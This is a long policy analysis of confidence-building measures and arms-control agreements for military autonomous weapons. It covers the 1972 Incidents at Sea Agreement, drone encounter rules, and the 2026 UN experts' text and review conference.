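During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships bumped into each other, and both countries' ships and aircraft made threatening movements, according to FAS, an American science policy group. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical discussion between naval officers, away from political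 publicity. The US secretary of the navy and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in May 1972.

The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy sea traffic. A ship that shadows the other fleet must keep a safe distance. Neither side may simulate an attack, for instance by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Captains use agreed signals to announce what they are about to do, and each navy warns of dangerous exercises several days ahead. Naval attachés exchange reports of collisions and other incidents, and the two navies meet every year to review the agreement.

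These reviews can partly substitute for a joint test. Both navies have seen the same encounter, so they can compare accounts and work out what went wrong without revealing how either would fight a war. But a review can cover only encounters that have already happened. The agreement also sets no minimum distance in metres, so it relies on captains to judge what is safe in a given sea. Software would need a number or some other definite test.

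CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart, concludes that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. Soviet warships were still shouldering American ships aside in the 1980s. Relations between the two countries had also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not be the only cause of the decline. But the two navies kept it in force when relations worsened again, which suggests that both found it useful.

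### The drone over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. The drone crashed in international waters. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighter's actions would have violated the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as manned craft, so it did not protect the Reaper.

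The encounter exposes a gap in the rules, but it was not an interaction failure, because people controlled both aircraft, one of them remotely, and the Russian pilot was harassing the drone on purpose. CNAS doubts that a confidence-building measure would have prevented the collision, since a state can still choose to break such a rule. Extending the agreement to drones would at least have made the incident a clear violation that the United States could raise at the next review.

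More recent rules have similar gaps. The United States and China signed a memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, and Pacific navies adopted a Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea the same year. Shugart finds that both exclude uncrewed vessels from their definitions of warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at the other side's personnel, but it does not mention blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. Those actions could be more dangerous than shining a laser at a crew, because they may deprive an autonomous craft of the information it needs to recognise a harmless encounter.

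### Publishing how weapons are tested

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that governments publicly stress the importance of testing autonomous weapons, publish their testing procedures and agree on international standards. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other states to carry them out but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons.

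Openness about testing could slow the race to the bottom on safety, but a public statement is easy to make, and the rival may not believe it. Horowitz and Scharre warn that principles sound hollow when a state plainly ignores them, and that this can weaken the principles for everyone else.

Experience with biological weapons suggests that honest declarations can also create suspicion. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to submit regular forms about relevant activities, but *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Puscas of the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, reports that submissions have been scant and inconsistent. If a state makes a mistake because its staff are short of time or its agencies fail to coordinate, other states may suspect it of hiding something. A military that describes an old version of its test procedures could raise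 the same suspicion.

A system card would be a more detailed disclosure, setting out what an AI system is for, where it fails and what testers found when they attacked it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), which records a workshop organised by OpenAI and a Berkeley laboratory, recommends adding the risk that military users will rely on a system too much. The card could help outsiders interpret the system's behaviour after an accident. Experts disputed, for example, what a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had done in Libya after a 2021 report to the UN Security Council described it as a lethal autonomous weapon. However, a rival would have trouble checking a system card, and the system's owner might exaggerate or understate what it can do.

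Sharing safety research may be less risky for some systems than for others. Shoker and colleagues argue that developers of foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and adapted to many tasks, can share research that makes these models safer without sharing what makes them more capable. For example, a chatbot can be trained to refuse questions about bombs without getting better at physics. For swarms, it is harder to avoid strengthening an adversary, which is Horowitz and Scharre's worry, except when the research concerns restraint. Research on how long a false sign of attack usually lasts, for instance, would help a swarm hold fire without helping it hit targets.

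Governments seem to prefer measures that commit them to little. At a closed workshop in May 2024, UNIDIR asked delegates from a range of states to score suggested measures from 1 to 4, once for political acceptability and once for likely impact. These are some of the averages that Puscas reports:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
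| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold military talks about scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas cautions that the scores illustrate the views of participating states, not all governments. Most of the differences between scores are small. States rated a national strategy the most acceptable measure, but a rival would learn almost nothing from it about when a drone opens fire. Some states may have scored the code of conduct lower because they want a binding treaty and fear that a voluntary code would weaken the case for one.

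Horowitz and Scharre see other drawbacks in a broad code of conduct. Disagreement over details could split the negotiations into competing forums, as they think happened with rules for cyberspace. A state that held back its weapons because of the code would also be vulnerable if its rival cheated. Horowitz and Scharre expect democracies to run this risk more often because their bureaucracies tend to comply with agreements their governments sign.

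### Calling the other side

Hotlines and regular military talks could answer questions that published documents leave open. Before a military sent an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, its officers could privately tell the other side what to expect and answer questions. Horowitz and Scharre think both sides can be franker in private because neither has to look strong. Talks could also prevent misunderstandings in particular scenarios. If officers on one side explained that their drones turn sharply when they lose satellite navigation, the other side could make sure its own software didn't treat the turn as an attack. That would fix one dangerous interaction without a test, provided the explanation was true and somebody had thought to ask about it.

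A communication channel is useful only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, China's military refused a call from the US defense secretary. Shoker and colleagues cite researchers who thought that Chinese officers saw such openness as a disadvantage, or feared blame for a mistake. Shugart adds that Beijing seems to treat military links as a reward for better American behaviour, whereas Washington thinks they are most useful when relations are worst. An automatic message between operations centres might avoid part of this problem, because no officer would have to decide whether to answer a call.

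Even a working hotline is too slow to stop an exchange of fire that lasts a second, but it can help prevent another one. It can also help before any shooting if one side already knows that something is wrong. Shugart proposes, among other measures, a way to report that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. The owner could send the craft's last known position and heading, and say whether it was armed and when its fuel would run out. The other side could then keep its own craft away.

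A dishonest government could send such a notice just before an attack and blame the software. The notice should therefore never oblige the other side to hold fire if the craft attacks. It would still be worth sending, because most forces can move out of the craft's way. If a state had already reported 30 lost drones and all of them had flown home or crashed harmlessly, its rival would also have some reason to believe the next report. But a state planning a major attack might be willing to sacrifice its reputation for honest reporting.

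Sharing reports of incidents and near misses could reveal problems earlier, as it does in aviation. Participants in the 2023 workshop could not agree on what should count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how others could verify a report. Reports of encounters between opposing weapons would be easier to verify, because each side could compare the other's report with its own sensor records. But sharing detailed records would also reveal how good a side's sensors are.

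The workshop also proposed joint red teaming and table-top exercises, shared datasets and evaluations, and labels for AI-generated content. Labels could help leaders recognise a forged order or video during a crisis. The joint exercises come closer to joint testing, but the workshop focused on foundation models, which are more likely to be used to advise commanders than to steer a drone at close quarters.

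### Rules for the encounter

An "international autonomous incidents agreement" is the proposal closest to the 1972 model. Horowitz and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous craft behave near each other, notice of deployments to disputed areas, and consultations between militaries, perhaps with a hotline for incidents as they happen. They also draw on prize law, which for centuries governed which ships a warship or privateer could attack and how it had to treat their crews. A captain months from home could not ask for instructions, so he needed the rules before he sailed, and an autonomous craft without a radio link is in much the same position.

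Rules of conduct, such as requiring drones to keep their distance, avoid one of the main difficulties of arms control because others can see whether a drone follows them without inspecting its software. According to CNAS, a rival can often check a craft's position, movement, lights, markings, broadcasts and everyday behaviour, and can sometimes tell whether it is armed. A rival cannot readily check whether software or a remote pilot controls the craft, or how it is programmed to respond in an emergency. CNAS therefore recommends that agreements concentrate on what others can observe.

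The same report proposes that the United States and China give uncrewed craft working radio frequencies so that crewed ships and aircraft can communicate with them where possible. Both sides would also avoid blinding each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or disrupting control and communication systems. These rules would help an autonomous craft tell a harmless approach from an attack.

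Signals that mark a craft as autonomous are harder to trust than distances. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show the missiles underneath, and the signal is convincing because the missiles are really there. But paint, lights or a radio code could mark a drone as autonomous even if it wasn't. Horowitz and Scharre point out that states would need strong reasons to mark their craft honestly, that one craft may switch between several levels of autonomy, and that operators have sometimes misunderstood their own systems. An outsider who misread a signal they trusted could be in more danger than one who had no signal.

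Ideally, breaking a rule would harm whoever broke it. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the ban on perfidy in war, which covers tricks such as pretending to surrender. If an army abuses the white flag, its enemies will stop accepting surrenders. Similarly, a navy that used the signal for "I am only avoiding a collision" to cover an attack could not expect anyone to believe the signal again. Losing that trust may be enough to deter a minor provocation, but probably not an attack meant to win a war.

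#### Keeping craft out

Rivals could also prevent some encounters by closing certain areas to autonomous systems. Horowitz and Scharre suggest doing this in places such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or areas where territorial claims overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in 1989. Their *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (United Nations, 1990) allowed for areas of special caution. But clashes are often most likely in places that both governments claim, and either government might think that withdrawing its drones would weaken its claim.

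Shugart tries to avoid this problem by having both sides agree in peacetime only on the kinds of area where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. Either military could then announce a specific area when tension rose. Neither would have to give up a claim permanently, but they would have to agree on the boundaries during a crisis, when agreement would be harder to reach. Small drones are also easy to hide, so each side might suspect the other of leaving some behind.

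#### Nuclear weapons

Horowitz and Scharre propose that nuclear states keep people in control of every decision to launch, and that they put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that are meant to return, such as bombers and submarines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed craft of this kind. CNAS proposes a wider ban on nuclear weapons, covering all uncrewed ships, aircraft and undersea vessels on both sides. The wider ban would cover Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed undersea vehicle then under development. The narrower ban might not cover it if it counts as a torpedo rather than a craft meant to return.

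The same CNAS report lists the presence of nuclear weapons among the things that a rival cannot readily check, so this proposal does not follow the report's own advice to stick to what others can observe. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that weak checks may be acceptable for their proposal for human control of launches, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep people in control and would lose little if another state cheated. States that most fear losing their leaders in a first strike might refuse to sign, because an automatic system could still retaliate. If such a state signed and gave up that system, it might have more reason to launch early on a doubtful warning.

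### Restraint in the software

Autonomous weapons could also follow what Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture", firing only if fired upon. If every state followed this rule, no encounter should begin with a shot. A government could announce the rule on its own, and other governments would have a reason to follow it if they also wanted to avoid a clash.

A shoot-second rule would not have prevented the exchange of fire between the two swarms in Altmann and Sauer's case, because the first swarm to fire had wrongly detected an attack. The rule therefore needs a safeguard against false alarms, such as a delay, confirmation from another kind of sensor, or a person's approval. It could also limit return fire to the craft that fired, so that one mistake doesn't spread through both swarms.

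Restraint is hard to maintain when it makes a weapon much less useful. Before the First World War, prize law required a warship to stop a merchant ship and provide for the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk itself. States did not adapt the rules, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. If a delay usually led to a drone's destruction, militaries would probably abandon it too, so a workable delay has to leave enough time to respond to a real attack.

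### Two patrol drones

Suppose drones A and B are patrolling a disputed strait one kilometre apart, each with missiles that fly at 500 metres per second, and no rules apply. B swerves to avoid a flock of birds, and sunlight flashes off its wing. A's software mistakes the swerve and the flash for an attack and fires half a second later. Half a second after that, B detects A's missile and fires back. A's missile hits B two and a half seconds after the flash, and B's missile hits A half a second later. A's government now has a recording of what looked like a launch, and B's has evidence of an unprovoked attack.

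Now suppose the two governments have agreed on three rules. The drones stay at least three kilometres apart, a drone that swerves broadcasts a code explaining why, and neither returns fire until four seconds after the first sign of an attack. B swerves and sends the code, so A's software does not count the swerve as hostile. It still detects the flash and starts the four-second wait. A missile would cover only two of the three kilometres in that time, so A can use the wait to search for one by radar, and it finds nothing. Both drones continue their patrols, and the two militaries can discuss the recordings at their next review.

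If B had really fired, A would still have had two seconds after the wait to launch its own missile. The safe distance depends on the speed of the missile and the time each drone needs:

distance = missile speed × (delay + time needed to respond)

With these numbers, the drones need to be 500 × (4 + 2), or 3,000, metres apart. If one side fields a missile that flies at 1,000 metres per second, the distance has to rise to 6,000 metres or the delay has to fall to one second. A rule on delay therefore depends on a rule on distance, and both need revision when weapons get faster. Distance gives hardly any protection against a laser, which hits almost as soon as it fires.

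The delay will not prevent every mistaken shooting. Suppose the drones meet 1,000 times a year, a sensor falsely reports a launch in one encounter in 500, and one false report in 20 lasts longer than four seconds. The delay would then reduce shootings caused by false reports from two a year to about one every ten years.

The delay also makes part of the problem easier for A to study without B's software. How long false reports last depends mainly on A's own sensors, the weather and the light, so A's engineers can measure it by flying near their own drones on sunny days. They still could not find out alone whether B's software would misread A's movements, and they would have to trust B's programmers to respect the delay too.

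B could send the code for a harmless swerve and then fire, but it would gain little from the lie. The code only explains the swerve, and A's radar would still detect the missile. B would gain far more if the code required A to hold fire, so a good signal should help the other side interpret a movement without requiring it to switch off its defences.

### How much of a joint test each measure replaces

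The third column draws on CNAS's lists for the measures they cover. The rest of the table is inferred from how each measure would work.

| Measure | What it reveals | Can the other side check it? | Part of a joint test it could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test procedures | How a military says it tests its weapons | Hardly | None of the encounter, but some assurance that each side has tested its own system |
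| Talks about scenarios | How officers expect their systems to react | Only against later behaviour | The search for situations that could go wrong |
| Incident reports and reviews | What a system did on one occasion | Partly, from its own records | Results, but only after a real encounter |
| Notice of lost control | That a craft no longer obeys, and where it was | Its movement, but not the reason for it | Some evidence of what a craft does without a radio link |
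| Agreed signals | What a craft's owner says it is doing | The signal, but not whether it is true | A check on whether each side misreads the other's movements |
| Safe distances | Where a craft is | Yes, if sensors can track it | None, but it gives both sides more time |
| Exclusion zones | Where a state will not send certain craft | Partly, since small craft can hide | None, because it prevents the encounter |
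| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | What a craft is not carrying | Not readily | None, but it limits the damage if an encounter goes wrong |
| Delay before return fire | The minimum time before a craft shoots back | Not until somebody shoots | A check on whether a brief false sign starts an exchange |
| Human approval | That software cannot fire alone | Not from outside | A check on whether two programs can start a fight by themselves |

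The last two measures come closest to providing the information a joint test would, but they are also among the hardest to check. Calm encounters reveal little about a drone's emergency settings. One way to learn more would be to provoke it, and CNAS mentions that an adversary may force an uncrewed system to react just to learn how it is programmed. A rule against harassment makes encounters safer but removes one of the few ways to see whether the other side's restraint is real. The cryptographic commitments and trusted chips described earlier might make up for some of this loss, if rivals could ever agree to use them.

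### Who would go first

China's attitude to verification makes these gaps harder to close. According to the 2024 CNAS report, Beijing tends to think inspections favour the stronger side. It also wants trust to come before inspections, whereas Western governments hope inspections will create trust. But some Chinese officers have shown interest in rules of conduct. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example. Since China prefers multilateral arrangements, CNAS suggests developing rules among the Pacific navies first and then adapting them for China and the United States.

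CNAS also recommends that the United States and its allies adopt some rules on their own before any negotiation. The advice drew on a table-top exercise it ran with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players faced a crisis in the South China Sea six years in the future. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines, and the United States and China had both deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. The players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or later broke them.

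Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to follow such rules anyway. For the same reason, a declaration would change American behaviour very little. Its main benefit would be to let Chinese programmers know what to expect. If they believed the declaration, they could write software that recognised an American drone's normal behaviour. One-sided restraint is riskier where it delays return fire, because a rival could exploit the delay.

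The exercise recorded experts' judgements in one invented crisis, so it cannot show how much any rule would reduce the risk of war. There was little early research on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. Founders Pledge, a charity, gave CNAS $100,000 to study one such measure, an autonomous incidents agreement. Its *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on these measures, where one participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

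A 2023 UNIDIR study divided the risks of AI into those arising from the technology, such as accidents and misunderstandings between people and machines, and those affecting international security, such as miscalculation and escalation. In 2024, UNIDIR examined which measures might address these risks. More recent writing often focuses on nuclear weapons. *Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 CNAS report cited by Horowitz (2026), covers AI and nuclear rivalry between the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz's own article argues that confidence-building measures could make military AI more likely to improve international security.

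### When a crisis comes

Confidence-building measures are weakest when relations are worst. CNAS proposes rules for uncrewed craft that either side could suspend at any time, except for a ban on nuclear weapons. Governments would find such an agreement easier to sign, but suspending the rules during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. Breaking a rule could also do more harm than never having had it, because the other side might use the breach to justify a stronger response.

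Leaders may also set the rules aside to show resolve without starting a war. Shooting down a drone kills nobody, so Shugart suggests that uncrewed craft could provide a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. After Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that it would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. A rule that gave drones the same protection as crewed aircraft might remove this option. But the option works only while people decide how to respond. If the drone's own software shoots back, or a nearby swarm joins in, the fighting may continue after the loss of one cheap machine.

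Rules can sometimes limit violence even when they fail to prevent it. India and China have several agreements on their disputed border, including limits on firearms. Deadly clashes still broke out in 2020, but the troops chose not to fire their guns and fought mainly with fists and clubs. CNAS thinks more might have died without the agreements. A drone would hold its fire in a similar clash only if its programmers had planned for fighting short of war.

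## What have states agreed so far?

A rule for encounters between automated weapons works only if both rivals follow it. When rivals negotiate in a forum where any member can block a decision, an agreement covers both sides but includes only what the most reluctant state will accept. Groups of willing states can agree to more, but the rivals that worry them most have often not joined.

### Principles and pledges

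The main forum of the first kind is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Its members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed, and in 2019 the members adopted 11 guiding principles. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all belong to the convention, so the principles cover states on both sides of several rivalries. Iran and North Korea have not joined.

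The non-binding principles call on states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful and to assess and reduce risks while they design, test and deploy it. The experts' 2019 report lists some of those risks, including unintended engagements and loss of control, which are similar to the danger of two swarms triggering each other. But neither document calls for states to disclose their test results.

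The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, goes further on testing. It covers decision aids as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states should test military AI rigorously for safety, security and effectiveness, within well-defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should monitor whether its critical safety features still work. They also promise to release appropriate information about how they do this. The declaration isn't binding either, and each state decides which uses to define and what information is appropriate to release. A military could therefore honour it without testing a swarm against a surrogate.

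The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, have lost the support of major powers as their documents have become more detailed. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. Russia was not invited. A similar number backed a fuller "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, which included robust testing and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. Strained relations between Washington and its European allies may have affected support as much as the wording did. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that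 governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but not tighter ones than their adversaries accepted.

The UN General Assembly includes both sides of nearly every rivalry, but its resolutions on weapons are only recommendations. Resolution 80/57, adopted in December 2025, called on the convention's members to complete the experts' work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, Russia and Israel were among the few states that voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The Assembly has also adopted resolutions on military AI more broadly and, over American and Russian opposition, on AI in nuclear command systems. None of these resolutions creates a way for rivals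 to compare how their weapons behave.

### The experts' text of September 2026

The convention's experts adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus at a session that formally ended on 4 September 2026. The elements are building blocks for a future agreement, which may or may not be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text, which was not yet public.

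The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text a week later, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that international humanitarian law applies, and requires human judgement and control. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk at every stage of a weapon's life. A full draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is more detailed, but states were still changing it in the final week. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute.

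#### Testing and predictability

Under the December draft, states should test weapons, including through "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", to make sure they understand what the weapons can and cannot do. On 3 September Russia proposed a shorter version that kept the realistic simulations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In an earlier United Nations transcript, Ukraine argued that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while Britain thought other methods might sometimes be enough.

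Two countries at war with each other were therefore both willing to endorse realistic simulation. But each would run its own simulations, using a stand-in for the other's software.

States also argued about which qualities a weapon needs. The chair's draft of 3 September kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable", which Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed defining predictability as the ability to anticipate a weapon's behaviour reliably under foreseeable conditions, and traceability as recording its inputs, outputs and behaviour well enough to reconstruct them. Traceability would help investigators establish which swarm fired first. Predictability might prevent the shooting, but only if "foreseeable conditions" include the response of a rival's software. A government could say that they don't,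 because it had no means of knowing what that response would be.

#### Reviews after an update

The clause on modifications could matter most for software that changes overnight. The December draft asks states to review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the effects it is expected to have. On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the corresponding clause. Turkey objected to the wording on legal reviews in general because it came from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Turkey has not joined. Ukraine replied at an earlier session that some states outside the protocol already review their weapons well, while some that have joined it have no review procedure at all.

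Even the December wording might not cover a dangerous update. For the two patrol drones, cutting the delay before return fire from four seconds to one would change one number in the software. The drone would still fire the same missile at the same kinds of target, so its owner might not consider the change significant. But the shorter delay could determine whether a flash of sunlight leads to an exchange of fire with the other drone.

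#### Exchanging information

The draft encourages states to voluntarily share their practices for legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. Britain considered this the most valuable part of the clause because it could build international confidence in how states review their weapons. The exchange covers how lawyers and engineers carry out a review, but not what they found about a particular swarm.

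Just before states adopted the report, Turkey said that nothing in it should be read as requiring states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, and that it created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but they have little to cite against it because the report contains no duty to share.

#### What the text leaves open

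The text is based on humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and protects civilians in particular. The December draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. Two swarms could destroy each other over an empty sea without injuring any civilians and still start a war. Whether the first shot was lawful would depend mainly on separate rules about when a state may use force at all.

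Requiring a person to approve every shot would close part of this gap, but Turkey understood the text to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand. Automatic return fire is a form of self-protection. Sri Lanka objected to a late change that asked for certain factors in human judgement to be considered only "as feasible", and warned that this might excuse unmonitored decisions by software in intense operations. A military would be most likely to say that human judgement was not feasible in operations such as an encounter that lasts a second.

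The text is also broader because, as In den Bosch explained, it covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers intended. A defensive gun that can choose and attack targets by itself could therefore count. Warning systems and decision aids would not count unless they formed part of a weapon, so the text would not cover every automated military system that might misread a rival.

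### The Seventh Review Conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Campaigners wanted a one-year deadline. Early on 21 November, the members instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument.

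Anews reports that the experts will also recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and that a binding protocol remains possible. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, describes how the members settled on the verb after some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". The chosen wording leaves room for a declaration or guidelines in 2028 instead of a treaty.

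The United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited by Yeni Şafak. Russia also dragged out the talks to prevent tighter limits, according to The Guardian's account in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). According to the same account, more than 100 states wanted a new treaty, and Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one. Israel has long opposed new binding rules, as reflected in its vote against resolution 80/57. China had asked in September for a mandate acceptable to all and supported developing rules within the convention, without saying whether they should be binding.

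In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted a smaller group of more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Those 66 are roughly half the membership, and under the consensus rule even a large majority would not have been enough. If each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Real governments influence one another, and most objections come from a few identifiable states, including those whose automated weapons are most likely to encounter each other.

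Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would probably get stronger rules sooner. But if the United States, Russia and China all stayed out, the treaty would do little about untested encounters between their weapons.

### The argument over binding rules

Supporters of new rules want them in place before armed forces come to depend on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and a loss of accountability. Austria said that without common rules, each state would interpret the law its own way. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will acquire such weapons. The International Committee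 of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law, contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable.

Russia says existing law already applies in full. It told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, that states should choose their own forms of human control, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. Turkey wants to protect research and industry, and does not want the experts' work to lead to a binding treaty. American delegates raised narrower legal objections to the draft, for instance that some rules of war do depend on the technology used. The Associated Press attributes the resistance of Russia, the United States and other leading developers to their wanting fewer constraints.

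Both sides are mostly arguing about whom a weapon kills and who is responsible, which only partly concerns interaction failure. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but two swarms that shot at each other's drones would not violate that ban. Its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might have more effect. If a state had to show that it could predict how its swarm would behave towards a rival's, testing against its own stand-ins for the rival's swarm might not be enough. The state would then have a reason to seek some form of joint test, and without one it might have to keep the two swarms apart. A government that opposes binding rules would presumably reject such a strict interpretation of the ban.

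Opponents of a new treaty have a fair point that it is unnecessary if existing treaties already forbid weapons whose effects nobody can control. But those treaties leave each state to judge its own weapons, and a state cannot judge how its system will interact with a rival's by examining only its own.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks than in the larger forums, though on narrower subjects. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers both sides of the most important rivalry in AI, but it is not a treaty, does not mention testing or verification, and does not include Russia. It also applies only to nuclear weapons, so a conventional swarm could still open fire without a person's approval and create a crisis in which leaders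 would have to decide whether to use them.

After Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. The Chinese account was more general but said that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification, and describes it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control.

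It is unclear whether the channel covers weapons. American officials had first proposed a way to report AI-related national security incidents, which could include a drone firing by mistake, but the published descriptions of the channel do not define an incident. Most of the examples experts gave in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were civilian or cyber incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into websites or an accidental attack shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did consider incidents affecting nuclear command systems, and thought news of them should reach both leaders quickly. The analyst Paul Triolo expected that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on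 how well it protects sensitive information, the same trade-off that hinders joint tests.

The governments planned another exchange by November, but as of early December neither seems to have announced that it took place. US and Chinese military officers did meet twice in November. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two governments are also preparing a memorandum on the subject. Officers then met in Shanghai to review the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

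The Shanghai talks may be the more promising place for rules on drones. Naval officers already use the talks every year to review real encounters, along with the rules that Shugart found leave uncrewed vessels out of their definition of a warship. Neither government has said it raised this gap. Such channels can also close when relations worsen. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore it only in November 2023.

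### Duties to share results or test together

None of these agreements obliges rivals to share test results or to test their weapons together.

| Agreement | Who has joined | Binding? | Testing and transparency | Does it reach both sides of a rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | Members of the convention | No | Reduce risks during design and testing | Yes for the United States, Russia and China, but not for Iran or North Korea |
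| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states | No | Test rigorously and release "appropriate" information | No, China and Russia are missing |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States and China | No | None | Yes, on nuclear decisions only |
| General Assembly resolution 80/57, 2025 | Addressed to the convention's members | No | None of its own | In principle, but the United States and Russia voted against it |
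| REAIM principles, 2026 | 35 states | No | Test robustly and share information on oversight where security allows | No, the United States and China did not sign |
| Experts' text, 2026 | 128 states | No | Drafts ask for realistic tests and encourage exchange on legal reviews | Yes, for members of the convention |
| Review Conference mandate, 2026 | Members of the convention | Only to continue the work | Left to the instrument | Yes, for members of the convention |
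| US–China dialogue and channel, 2026 | United States and China | No | Notice of incidents | Yes, but it may not cover weapons |

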